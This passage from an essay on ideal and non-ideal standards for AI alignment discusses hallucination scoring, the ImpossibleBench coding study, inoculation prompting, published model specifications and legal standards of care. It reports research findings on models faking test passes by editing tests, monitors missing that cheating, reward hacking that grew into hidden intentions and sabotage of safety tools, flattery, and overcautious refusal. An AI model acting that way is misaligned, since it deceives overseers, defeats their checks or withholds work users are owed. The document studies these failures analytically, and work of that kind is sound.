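Defenders of the ideal need to explain how it bears on the comparisons we have to make. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, takes one formulation of this link from the philosopher Jacob Barrett, in which one society is more just than another if and only if it is closer to the ideal in some respect that matters to justice. Barrett objects that this depends on how we measure closeness, and Pattison applies the objection to AI.

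If we measure closeness to the ideal by surface features, we run into the second-best problem, as the assistant did when it copied the expert's manner. We could instead measure it by what matters, but then the ideal is redundant, because we can rank the assistants in the table by their value to patients without mentioning a flawless one. The flawless assistant is ideal because it scores highest on that scale, so we need the scale before we can identify the ideal.

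This seems right about ranking, but knowing that one assistant scores 8.2 and another scores 7 doesn't show how far the better one falls short of the ideal. A hospital deciding whether to use that assistant, or a developer deciding whether to keep working on it, needs to know whether 8.2 is nearly perfect or still poor.

### Climbing towards a distant peak

Ideals might also guide long-term plans. If justice is like height in a mountain range, someone who always walks uphill may end up on a minor peak. Barrett gives two reasons this can happen. Two changes may each be good alone but bad together, which he calls combinatorial complexity. Or two changes may be good together even though making one first sets back the other, which he calls transitional complexity.

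The medical assistant could face transitional complexity. Suppose its developer trains it to decline all difficult questions. This prevents harm immediately, but the developer collects no evidence about how well the assistant would have answered them, and so can't teach it to recognise which ones it can answer reliably. A developer aiming at the ideal might accept a slower start, such as having the assistant draft answers to hard questions for doctors to correct.

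The objection to aiming at an ideal is that we don't know which design would be best in the long run or which steps lead to it, and our idea of the best design will probably change as we work towards it. Pattison adds that the ideal relevant to AI is likely to change as AI systems take on more responsibility in society.

However, the design changes more than the standard does. Giving every patient the right treatment is a stable aim, whereas a design such as "a chat assistant that refers half its patients to a doctor" may look foolish in three years. The developer who has doctors correct the drafts doesn't need to know what the final assistant will look like, and only needs to prefer steps that produce information and that people can reverse.

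### Alignment without an ideal

Pattison argues that developers of language models already work in the non-ideal way. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which doesn't require anyone to describe a perfect answer. People compare pairs of answers and mark which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

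Pattison offers further evidence from the rest of the development process. Developers deliberately try to provoke harmful outputs, then fix the faults they find. Their policies, which they expect to revise, mostly list things to avoid. Even Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to written principles, began with 16 principles that its researchers called ad hoc. He thinks the process is better pictured as climbing out of a pit by any available route than as climbing towards a summit.

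By contrast, he thinks earlier work on fair algorithms suffered from aiming at ideals. In a perfectly just world, race would make no difference to a loan decision, so some designers removed race from the data. But other facts, such as postcodes, acted as substitutes for race, and without data on race it was harder to find and correct the unfairness. The system looked closer to the ideal but could treat people less fairly.

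In the version of the article published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, Pattison goes further and argues that features critics see as defects, such as the lack of fixed principles and the constant updating, are strengths. He also treats the progress of alignment as evidence against the view that ideal theory must come first.

His description of the practice has independent support. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. But the review criticises this because it risks reducing complex ideas to a choice between two options. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, likewise stresses that preferences, instructions, interests and values are different targets. For example, a patient may prefer a reassuring answer that is against her interests.

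This matters for Pattison's claim that comparative training resists second-best problems. Suppose the people comparing the medical assistant's answers can't check the medicine and tend to choose whichever answer sounds more assured. Even if nobody involved has thought about an ideal, they will train the assistant to copy the expert's manner without her accuracy, and its value to patients will fall from 7 to 1.

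To call that result bad, we need a standard separate from the comparisons. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles for the people who make the comparisons. They might extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence about independent facts, or have their own authority over how the model should behave. If their choices are evidence, the facts are the standard and the choices can be wrong. Pattison may be right that developers don't state an ideal, but that doesn't mean they can do without a standard.

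*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than a standard of perfect justice or anyone's preferences. It adds that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. A medical assistant that its users liked could then still fail by the norms of medical advice. *Aligning with Ideal Values* (2025), an article listed on PhilPeople, goes further in the opposite direction from Pattison by proposing to anchor AI in moral expertise.

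Another of Pattison's examples counts against his own view, because it shows that "less harm" is an incomplete standard. He notes that a model trained for too long to avoid harm stops answering, since silence is almost always harmless. He takes this to show that the model has learned to reduce harm rather than pursue an ideal, but a silent model is also useless. *Helpful, harmless, honest* (2025) finds tensions among the three goals that developers commonly set, and an instruction to pick the better answer doesn't settle how to trade one goal against another.

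Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) argue in *Desired behaviors* that an ethics focused on controlling models' behaviour weakens its practitioners' capacity for more substantive ethical judgements and for political decisions about how to live with AI.

The progress so far is also weaker evidence than Pattison suggests. Models have become less likely to produce abuse and criminal advice, which shows that developers can improve models without first describing perfection. It doesn't show that developers who started from an ideal would have done worse, because there is no such group to compare them with. Pattison allows that ideals may help with long-range planning, doing good rather than avoiding harm, and deep moral disagreements. Some published model specifications already describe good conduct as well as prohibited conduct.

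### Almost always acceptable

Another response to an unreachable ideal is to set a lower standard. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that people can't fully align or control an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the broad competence of humans and other animals. At most, they can get it to behave in ways that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time, though the behaviour won't necessarily be optimal. In Minai's view, we should expect no more of an AGI than we do of well-behaved people and trained animals.

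Minai has several reasons for this:

- There is no single set of human values for a system to align with.
- Nobody can foresee every situation that the system will meet.
- A system that keeps learning may lose the good habits it started with.
- The qualities that make a system useful, such as autonomy and creativity, also make it able to deceive, disobey and do harm.

Minai concludes too much from the last reason. An agent that is able to deceive people won't necessarily do so, just as every competent adult can lie but some rarely do. A useful agent may therefore behave well even if nobody can guarantee that it will. Minai's point about unforeseen situations is a better reason to doubt that anyone will achieve perfection.

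"Expect" is also ambiguous. If it means "predict", Minai's advice is sensible, since a company that plans for occasional misconduct will be better prepared than one that doesn't. If it means "require", the conclusion needs further argument. We predict that drivers will sometimes run red lights, but we still require them to stop at every one. The principle that "ought implies can" would excuse a system only from the particular acts it can't perform, and Minai hasn't shown that every lapse will be a failure to perform one of those.

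The comparison with people and animals leaves out the effect of scale. A person who behaves acceptably in 9,999 of 10,000 decisions is doing very well, but a system with the same record that makes 100 million decisions a day would behave unacceptably 10,000 times a day. The "almost everyone" standard has a similar weakness, since a system could meet it while regularly mistreating the same small group.

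Minai's standard does have a practical advantage. If someone puts numbers on "almost", a regulator or hospital can use it as a threshold for deciding whether to allow a system, whereas every real system fails a test of perfection. But a threshold doesn't rank the systems above it. The cautious medical assistant and the one that can identify its weak spots might both be acceptable, and a developer who cared only about acceptability would have no reason to prefer the second.

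### Keeping the ideal out of the training

A designer can train a system towards a target chosen for its effects and still judge the system against an ideal. In the optimal reward problem, for example, the designer rewards the agent with R and judges the result by U. The designer of the medical assistant could likewise train it to hedge and still measure its results against the flawless assistant's 10.

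The combination works only if people keep the two scores separate. Suppose the developer trains the assistant always to hedge and also grades it on how often it hedges. After an upgrade raises its accuracy to 95%, the assistant will still get full marks, even though its patients get 7 instead of 8.5. Grading it by the patients' results would reveal the loss and show that the target needs changing.

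The flawless assistant is the wrong standard for assigning blame for a shortfall. If the cautious assistant can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, 7 points is the most it can achieve, and falling 3 points short of perfection is not a failure on its part. Its developer can use that gap to see how much room there is for improvement. An evaluator should therefore record both what a flawless system would have achieved and, as far as it can be estimated, what this one could have achieved.

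A reward such as the bonus for checking also raises a worry about honesty, because it gives the system a misleading picture of what its designer values. With language models, developers could avoid this by giving reasons as well as rewards. The instruction could explain that an expert would answer plainly, but that the assistant should send patients to a doctor because it is wrong more often than the expert is. This would truthfully state both the standard and the target. Experiments would need to test whether a model given such an instruction hedges at the right times.

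## What models do when a demand exceeds their ability

In the experiments closest to that one, researchers tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer and count how often it says "I don't know". Others have given models tasks that nobody can complete honestly, or changed the instructions that a model reads during training.

### Tests that reward guessing

A student who doesn't know an answer should still guess if blanks and mistakes both score 0, because a guess might be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models face the same incentive, and that this helps explain why they keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

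"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors. If two models know the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on nearly all of these tests. Developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods, so they select for guessing.

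Some questions are beyond any model's ability. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training can reduce such errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain. If ought implies can, no system has a duty to answer every question correctly, but it could still have a duty not to present guesses as facts.

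Kalai and colleagues propose a different way of scoring. The tester picks a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score is greater than 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 and 9 when t is 0.9. When t is 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary marking.

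The original migration case fits this scheme. Subtracting 6 from each of its outcomes (10, 6 and 0) and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0 and −1.5. A penalty of 1.5 corresponds to t = 0.6, the same threshold as before.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore want testers to state the penalty in each question, so that it is clear how cautious the answer should be.

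### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this in February 2026 on four leading models, using 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition they didn't mention scoring. In others they either told the model to make its best guess every time or told it how much credit it would get for abstaining. The net score below is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

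| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 46% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every model got a better net score when it knew the rule. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. This fits the evidence that models overestimate their own chances of success.

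The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard raised Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.21 but cut its accuracy from 49% to 36%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. It helped slightly even with no penalty, because the model then used its two attempts to pick the better answer.

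Some of the results favour a demanding target. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions when nobody mentioned scoring, and telling it to guess raised its accuracy by 9 percentage points. It had evidently been withholding some correct answers. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, was more cautious still:

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
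| Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The instruction to guess produced almost ten extra wrong answers for each extra right one. That might suit an archivist who is looking for leads and will check each one, but it would be a very bad trade-off for a patient asking about a drug.

The same instruction made a comparison between models fairer. Without it, the older o4-mini scored 20.6% to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%, although o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrong. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. So a tester who wants to measure how much a model knows has good reason to demand an answer to every question, even if the model shouldn't behave that way with the public.

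These experiments show that a stated penalty changes what a model does. They changed the questions and not the training, so they don't measure how much of today's guessing comes from how developers have scored models in the past. They also give no reason to stop regarding the right answer as the ideal, since it earns full marks under every version of the scoring. The penalty only changes what a model should do when it probably can't give the right answer, which makes abstaining a kind of fallback duty.

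Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a penalty, so tests that leave it out are closer to everyday use. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how models express doubt when nobody asks them to. The models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was a poor guide for the reader, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. The models' wording scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

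Some of the questions in that study did not say what they were about. A model that answered one had to fill in the subject itself, and 52.0% of these answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%) mentioned an assumption or pointed out that something was missing, and the rest treated the question as complete. The models could always ask for clarification instead, and sometimes did, so the incomplete questions did not force them to guess.

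### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Programmers often check code with unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. An agent that can't make its code pass might change the tests instead. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens by altering the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. The description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. No honest solution can pass, so the share of tasks a model passes is the share on which it broke the rules. The researchers call this cheating, and we can use the word without assuming anything about intent.

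The researchers built one set of 103 self-contained programming problems and another of 349 repairs to real software, many involving several files. Each task came in two versions, one with a single expected result changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing test. For the repairs, the researchers threw out any task that the original correct solution or an empty one would pass.

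Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family took part. The standard instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were faulty. GPT-5 nevertheless cheated on 76% of the repairs with one changed result, but only 2.9% of the self-contained problems of the same type. On the repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

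The Claude and Qwen models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed.

These tasks resemble the missing-access variant of the migration. The models could not pass the tests honestly, but they could stop and say so. "Ought implies can" therefore excuses them for not passing the tests, but not for faking a pass.

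### What changed the cheating rate

Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions and the set-up. The table gives cheating rates on the tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording instead of loose | Self-contained problems | 92% → 1% | o3: over 85% → 33% |
| Strict wording instead of loose | Software repairs | 66% → 54% | Claude Opus 4.1: 55% → 50% |
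| Adding a way to hand over to a human | Software repairs | 54% → 9% | o3: 49% → 12% |

The loosest wording told models both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. Some of what the researchers counted as cheating under that wording may have been models choosing one of two conflicting orders. But this can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time under a wording that didn't tell them to pass the tests.

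The strict wording demanded more of the model by forbidding it from tailoring code to the tests, but less by telling it to stop. On the original, solvable problems, the wording made no statistically significant difference to performance. So at least on short problems, a developer could insist on honest work without measurably reducing performance.

On the longer repairs, giving models a way to end the job worked better than strict wording alone. The standard instructions already told them to stop if the tests were faulty, but the set-up kept reporting failed tests and asking for another attempt. In the revised set-up, a model could end the job by submitting a short phrase that flagged the task for a human. Performance on solvable tasks fell only slightly. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so developers can't assume that a model will use it just because it's available.

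Averaged over all the models, allowing several attempts raised the pass rate on solvable repairs from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the rate of cheating on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. If a hypothetical company had 1,000 jobs, 100 of them impossible, the extra attempts would give it about 27 more finished jobs and 5 more fakes. That would be worthwhile unless a fake did more than five times as much harm as a finished job did good, as it easily might if the job were a database migration.

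Zhong and colleagues found that the easier a software repair was, the more often models cheated when a faulty test made it impossible. They suggest that on a hard task a model may need a long time to understand the software before it can find a shortcut. The result counts against the idea that models cheat mainly because developers ask too much of them, since that would lead us to expect more cheating on harder tasks, which are closer to the limits of the models' skill.

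Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding them cut it almost to zero, but the models then did worse on solvable tasks. Letting the models read but not change the tests preserved honest performance and prevented the most common form of cheating among the Claude models, though not subtler forms.

Catching cheating afterwards is harder. Two Claude models used as monitors to review the records caught 86–89% of the cheating on the self-contained problems but only 42–65% on the repairs. One monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that its code preserved "backward compatibility", meaning it still worked with older software, although the task was to stop using the old option names. A company that graded its agents by whether the tests passed, and relied on a monitor to catch cheating, would give full marks to many solutions that cheated.

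Developers run similar tests, but their published results are hard to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers "reward hacking", or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. According to Zhong and colleagues, the later card for Claude Opus 4.1 included impossible tasks but didn't disclose how Anthropic built or scored them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact.

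"Pass all the tests" is therefore a risky target when some tests may be wrong. That doesn't discredit the underlying standard that the code should do what the description asks. Zhong and colleagues used that standard to decide which passes were cheating.

### Permitting a fault during training

A demand that is badly checked or impossible to meet may do more damage during training than in use, because whatever the model does to satisfy it can become a habit and lead to other misbehaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The paper's title attributes this wider misbehaviour to reward hacking.

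Better checking is the obvious remedy, but it can be expensive or impossible. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tests changing the training instructions instead. Suppose a developer trains a model on coding problems whose sample solutions cheat by returning the one value that the visible test expects. If the instructions simply ask for a working function, the model learns to cheat on such requests. If the developer adds a request for code that passes only the visible test, the same solutions follow the instructions. The developer drops the added request after training, hoping the model has learned to cheat only when told to.

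This explanation predicts that instructions that draw out more misbehaviour before training will protect better against it. Training changes a model in whatever way makes the sample answers more likely, and those answers call for less change if the instruction already makes the untrained model misbehave. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions tended to follow this pattern, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction made the untrained model cheat, probably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, yet some still protected against cheating. The explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete.

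The researchers tested the method on small models in four settings:

- Cheating on code. They trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on solutions that cheated. With two of the four added instructions, it ended up writing more correct solutions than before the training.
- False patterns. They trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating, then tested it on reviews where the pattern was reversed. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the false pattern had cost.
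- Flattery. They trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which the user's answer to a maths problem was always right and the model praised it. Most instructions that told the model to take the user's answer as correct made it less likely to endorse wrong answers later, including on other kinds of problem. Its own maths usually got slightly worse.
- Abuse. They trained Qwen 2 7B on persuasive but toxic replies from an online forum. Four of the five instructions made its later replies less abusive than a polite instruction given only after training did, and the replies became slightly more persuasive.

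Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on using a particular programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the wording between training and use. The method also didn't significantly harm the skills being taught when the training examples had no faults.

Most of these results concern the fault itself, not its spread to unrelated behaviour. The evidence on spread comes mainly from a separate 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that when the training instructions described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant", it very rarely behaved maliciously once that description was removed.

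Wichers and colleagues do not lower their standard when they use inoculation, in which the developer tells the model that cheating is fine. They still judge the trained model by whether its code works on tests it has never seen. The permission is a target they chose for its effects, like the false advice to Feldman's ornery child.

Inoculation is compatible with the finding that strict wording reduces cheating on impossible tasks. Zhong and colleagues changed the instructions given to finished models, while Wichers and colleagues changed the instructions attached to training examples. A developer can therefore permit the fault in training and forbid it in use. Wichers and colleagues also tried adding a demand for good behaviour after training, which slightly improved the results of most of the inoculated models in the restaurant setting. Used alone, with ordinary instructions during training,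 this demand generally did worse than inoculation.

The method requires the developer to know about the fault beforehand and be able to describe it. Small changes of wording can also matter a great deal. In the flattery setting, "behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective. Early experiments suggest that the protection may weaken as training goes on. Wichers and colleagues tested only models that were learning from sample answers, and did not try reinforcement learning, which is how the coding model in Anthropic's paper went wrong. They mention parallel work by Azarbal and colleagues that does use reinforcement learning.

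An inoculated model may also still show the fault when asked to. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to misbehave on request, and one of those was also more likely to follow harmful instructions in general. Tan and colleagues easily brought back the malicious behaviour by telling an inoculated model that it was evil. The prompts "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree. A company that inoculated its coding agent would therefore need to test it with the instructions customers actually write, since an innocent one might resemble the training instruction closely enough to bring the fault back.

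## The standards that developers and regulators now set

A developer that permits a fault during training but forbids it in use has to decide how the finished model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on this. Regulators also set standards, and those for driverless cars are among the most developed.

OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. The current version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more weight on good judgement in situations a model's instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old version and found the two philosophically and practically similar. The examples below come from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), so some details may have changed. Neither company sorts its guidance by the philosophers' positions,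 so the classifications here are inferences.

### Ideals and allowances in the Model Spec

Some of the guidance describes a flawless agent. OpenAI says its models "should ensure that all factual claims about the world are correct", which no system will ever manage. But the guidance immediately adds that a model that isn't confident enough should look the answer up, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer.

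OpenAI also grades sample answers, including ones that fall short. For a hard problem from a mathematics contest, only a correct solution fully complies. If the model tries several approaches and admits that it couldn't solve the problem, the answer has "minor issues". A confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is refusing to try because the problem is too hard. This resembles McKinsey's ranked duties, since a model that tries and honestly reports failure has missed its first duty but met a lower one.

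OpenAI is more lenient when a model is asked for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a string of characters that a program computes from the text. Language models are very bad at computing hashes without a tool, and OpenAI counts "I'm not sure", with a recommendation to use the proper tool, as full compliance. It therefore marks a model down for being unable to solve a contest mathematics problem but not for being unable to compute a hash. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have expected its models to learn contest mathematics and seen no point in their learning to compute hashes unaided. If so, it judged the mathematics answer against the unrestricted ideal and the hash answer against the best this system could do.

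OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. If the outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −5 and −10, and p is the chance of being right, a confident answer is worth 20p − 10 on average and a hedged one is worth 13p − 5. The model should then answer confidently when p is above about 0.71, hedge when it is between about 0.38 and 0.71, and otherwise give no answer. If a confident mistake is worth −30 instead, the order of the outcomes is the same, but the model should answer confidently only when p is above about 0.93. OpenAI partly addresses this by telling models to express more doubt when a mistake could do serious harm.

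The principle that "ought implies can" appears almost word for word. A model may set aside an instruction that is beyond its capabilities, but it should say so and follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it cannot proceed. The coding agent without write access would therefore comply by reporting the missing permission. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

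Other passages require the model to allow for its own mistakes. When a user wants old emails deleted, the model, in the approved reply, warns that a mistaken deletion would be hard to undo and offers to archive the emails instead. Before any irreversible step, the model should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. This caution looks actualist, because the model chooses a less ambitious course in view of the mistakes it might make. Possibilists who follow Zimmerman would also accept it, because these mistakes are unintentional, unlike shortcuts that the model could choose to avoid.

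The late-shortcut variant, in which the agent could run its check but won't, is harder to classify. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, in the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. That wording is compatible with both the actualist view, that the skipped check is a foreseeable consequence of accepting the job, and the possibilist view, that it shouldn't count against accepting.

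OpenAI also sets rules that allow no exceptions. An agent must stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. An absolute rule makes most sense for an agent whose judgement sometimes fails, because a flawless agent would know when an exception would help. But OpenAI may have a second reason. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI values human autonomy and doesn't want models to decide for themselves which instructions serve society. On that view, the rule might be right even for an agent that never made mistakes.

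### A target up to three months ahead

OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. It usually writes the document to describe the behaviour it is aiming for zero to three months ahead, a middle course between describing its current models and setting an ideal for the distant future. It wants the document to reflect what it already does or has concrete plans to do soon.

This resembles securitism applied to the company, because the target is roughly what OpenAI can achieve by acting on its present plans, and it has a similar weakness. A document written this way may omit a fault that nobody knows how to fix within a few months, and an evaluator who relied on the document would miss it. The demand that every factual claim be correct is a useful exception, because models will still fall short of it in three years.

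Some rules exist only because models were not clever enough to do without them. OpenAI used to tell models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but its newer models have learned to do this without the instruction, through reinforcement learning. A securitist would treat the old rule like the checklist in the migration case, requiring it only for as long as the model needed it to get the right answer. The August 2026 update removed outdated guidance written for models that didn't reason before answering, but the standard was still a correct answer.

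OpenAI gives four reasons why its models fall short:

- Training may lag behind changes to the document.
- Training may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour.
- No training can cover every situation.
- A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

When training has taught the wrong behaviour, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Model Spec. Changing the document can be justified, since a rule may turn out to be bad. But a company can also edit its standard to match the model's behaviour without improving anything. Publishing each version helps because outsiders can compare them, as Mowshowitz did. OpenAI has also released a set of tests that covers as much of the document as possible. It reports broad improvement over time, while noting that older models score slightly lower because they are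 measured against policies written after them.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is more explicitly a statement of ideals. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to them and promises to be open about the gaps, for example in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models.

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude. The constitution uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. Anthropic is therefore like Feldman's adviser, who chooses words partly for their effect on the listener. This makes the constitution both a standard and a target, and it could succeed as one but fail as the other.

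Anthropic suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for how Claude differs from that person. For example, Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation, so it has reason to be cautious before taking any drastic step. The adjustment brings the standard of an ideal professional closer to the best that Claude could actually do.

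Anthropic also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. Claude should keep to them even when an argument for an exception seems compelling, including one of its own. Anthropic accepts some loss of ethical nuance in return for reliability. This reasoning is close to actualism, with Anthropic as the agent, because Anthropic chooses the rule based on what Claude would actually do under it, including when Claude's reasoning would go wrong.

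Anthropic considers it fine for Claude to report that it can't complete a task as specified, and much better than getting round a safeguard. The models in ImpossibleBench often failed to meet the same duty to report.

### The reasonable person

Courts had to decide how to judge agents with limited abilities long before AI developers did. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer had stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The stack ignited and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly to the best of his judgement and shouldn't suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The court rejected this and held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence, because a standard that varied with each person's judgement would be too vague to apply.

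This standard is lower than the unrestricted ideal, since ordinary prudent people make mistakes, but it is still higher than some defendants could meet. It is close to Louise's suggestion that nobody may plan around a failure that a normal agent would avoid, but courts use it to decide who pays, not what someone should do next.

*Nettleship v Weston* (1971) is a harder case for anyone who thinks that ought implies can. A learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the man teaching her. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, although a learner by definition can't reliably meet it. One reason was that drivers carry insurance, so the decision mostly determined who would pay. The law let her drive under supervision but still judged her liability by a standard above her ability.

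English law makes some allowances, such as judging a child by what is reasonable at that age. Nobody has yet established what the equivalent would be for a newly trained model. There is also less reason to offer one, because a child has to grow up among other people, while a company can test a model for as long as it likes before releasing it to the public.

### Careful and competent drivers

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles aimed at making driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The vehicles must also make the roads safer overall. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation published in June, contains a draft of these principles. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

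The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. The government chose the competent and careful driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The government thinks it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions.

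The Act would have allowed a higher standard. The government objected that nobody had defined one, that it might conflict with international rules, and that it would delay vehicles that could save lives. One respondent warned that very cautious cars might provoke people to drive more aggressively around them. That would be a second-best problem of the kind Lipsey and Lancaster described, because moving one road user closer to the ideal would make the road more dangerous.

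The government rejected a numerical target mainly because it lacked data. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles. A fleet that was no safer would still have about a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without a serious crash, so having none over that distance would be only just enough to show convincingly that a fleet was safer. Small trials in a few places can't produce such evidence before authorisation.

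The draft therefore describes a careful driver as one who keeps control, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, deals safely with other road users and adapts to the conditions. *Automated vehicles* assumes that cars which behave this way will together be as safe as careful drivers. This may well be true, but the medical assistant that copied an expert's confident manner shows how copying good behaviour can go wrong. A car has different sensors and weaknesses from a person, so a following distance that is safe for a person might be wrong for the car. The government will also have to report every year on how safe the vehicles actually are, which should reveal any mismatch between careful behaviour and safety, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

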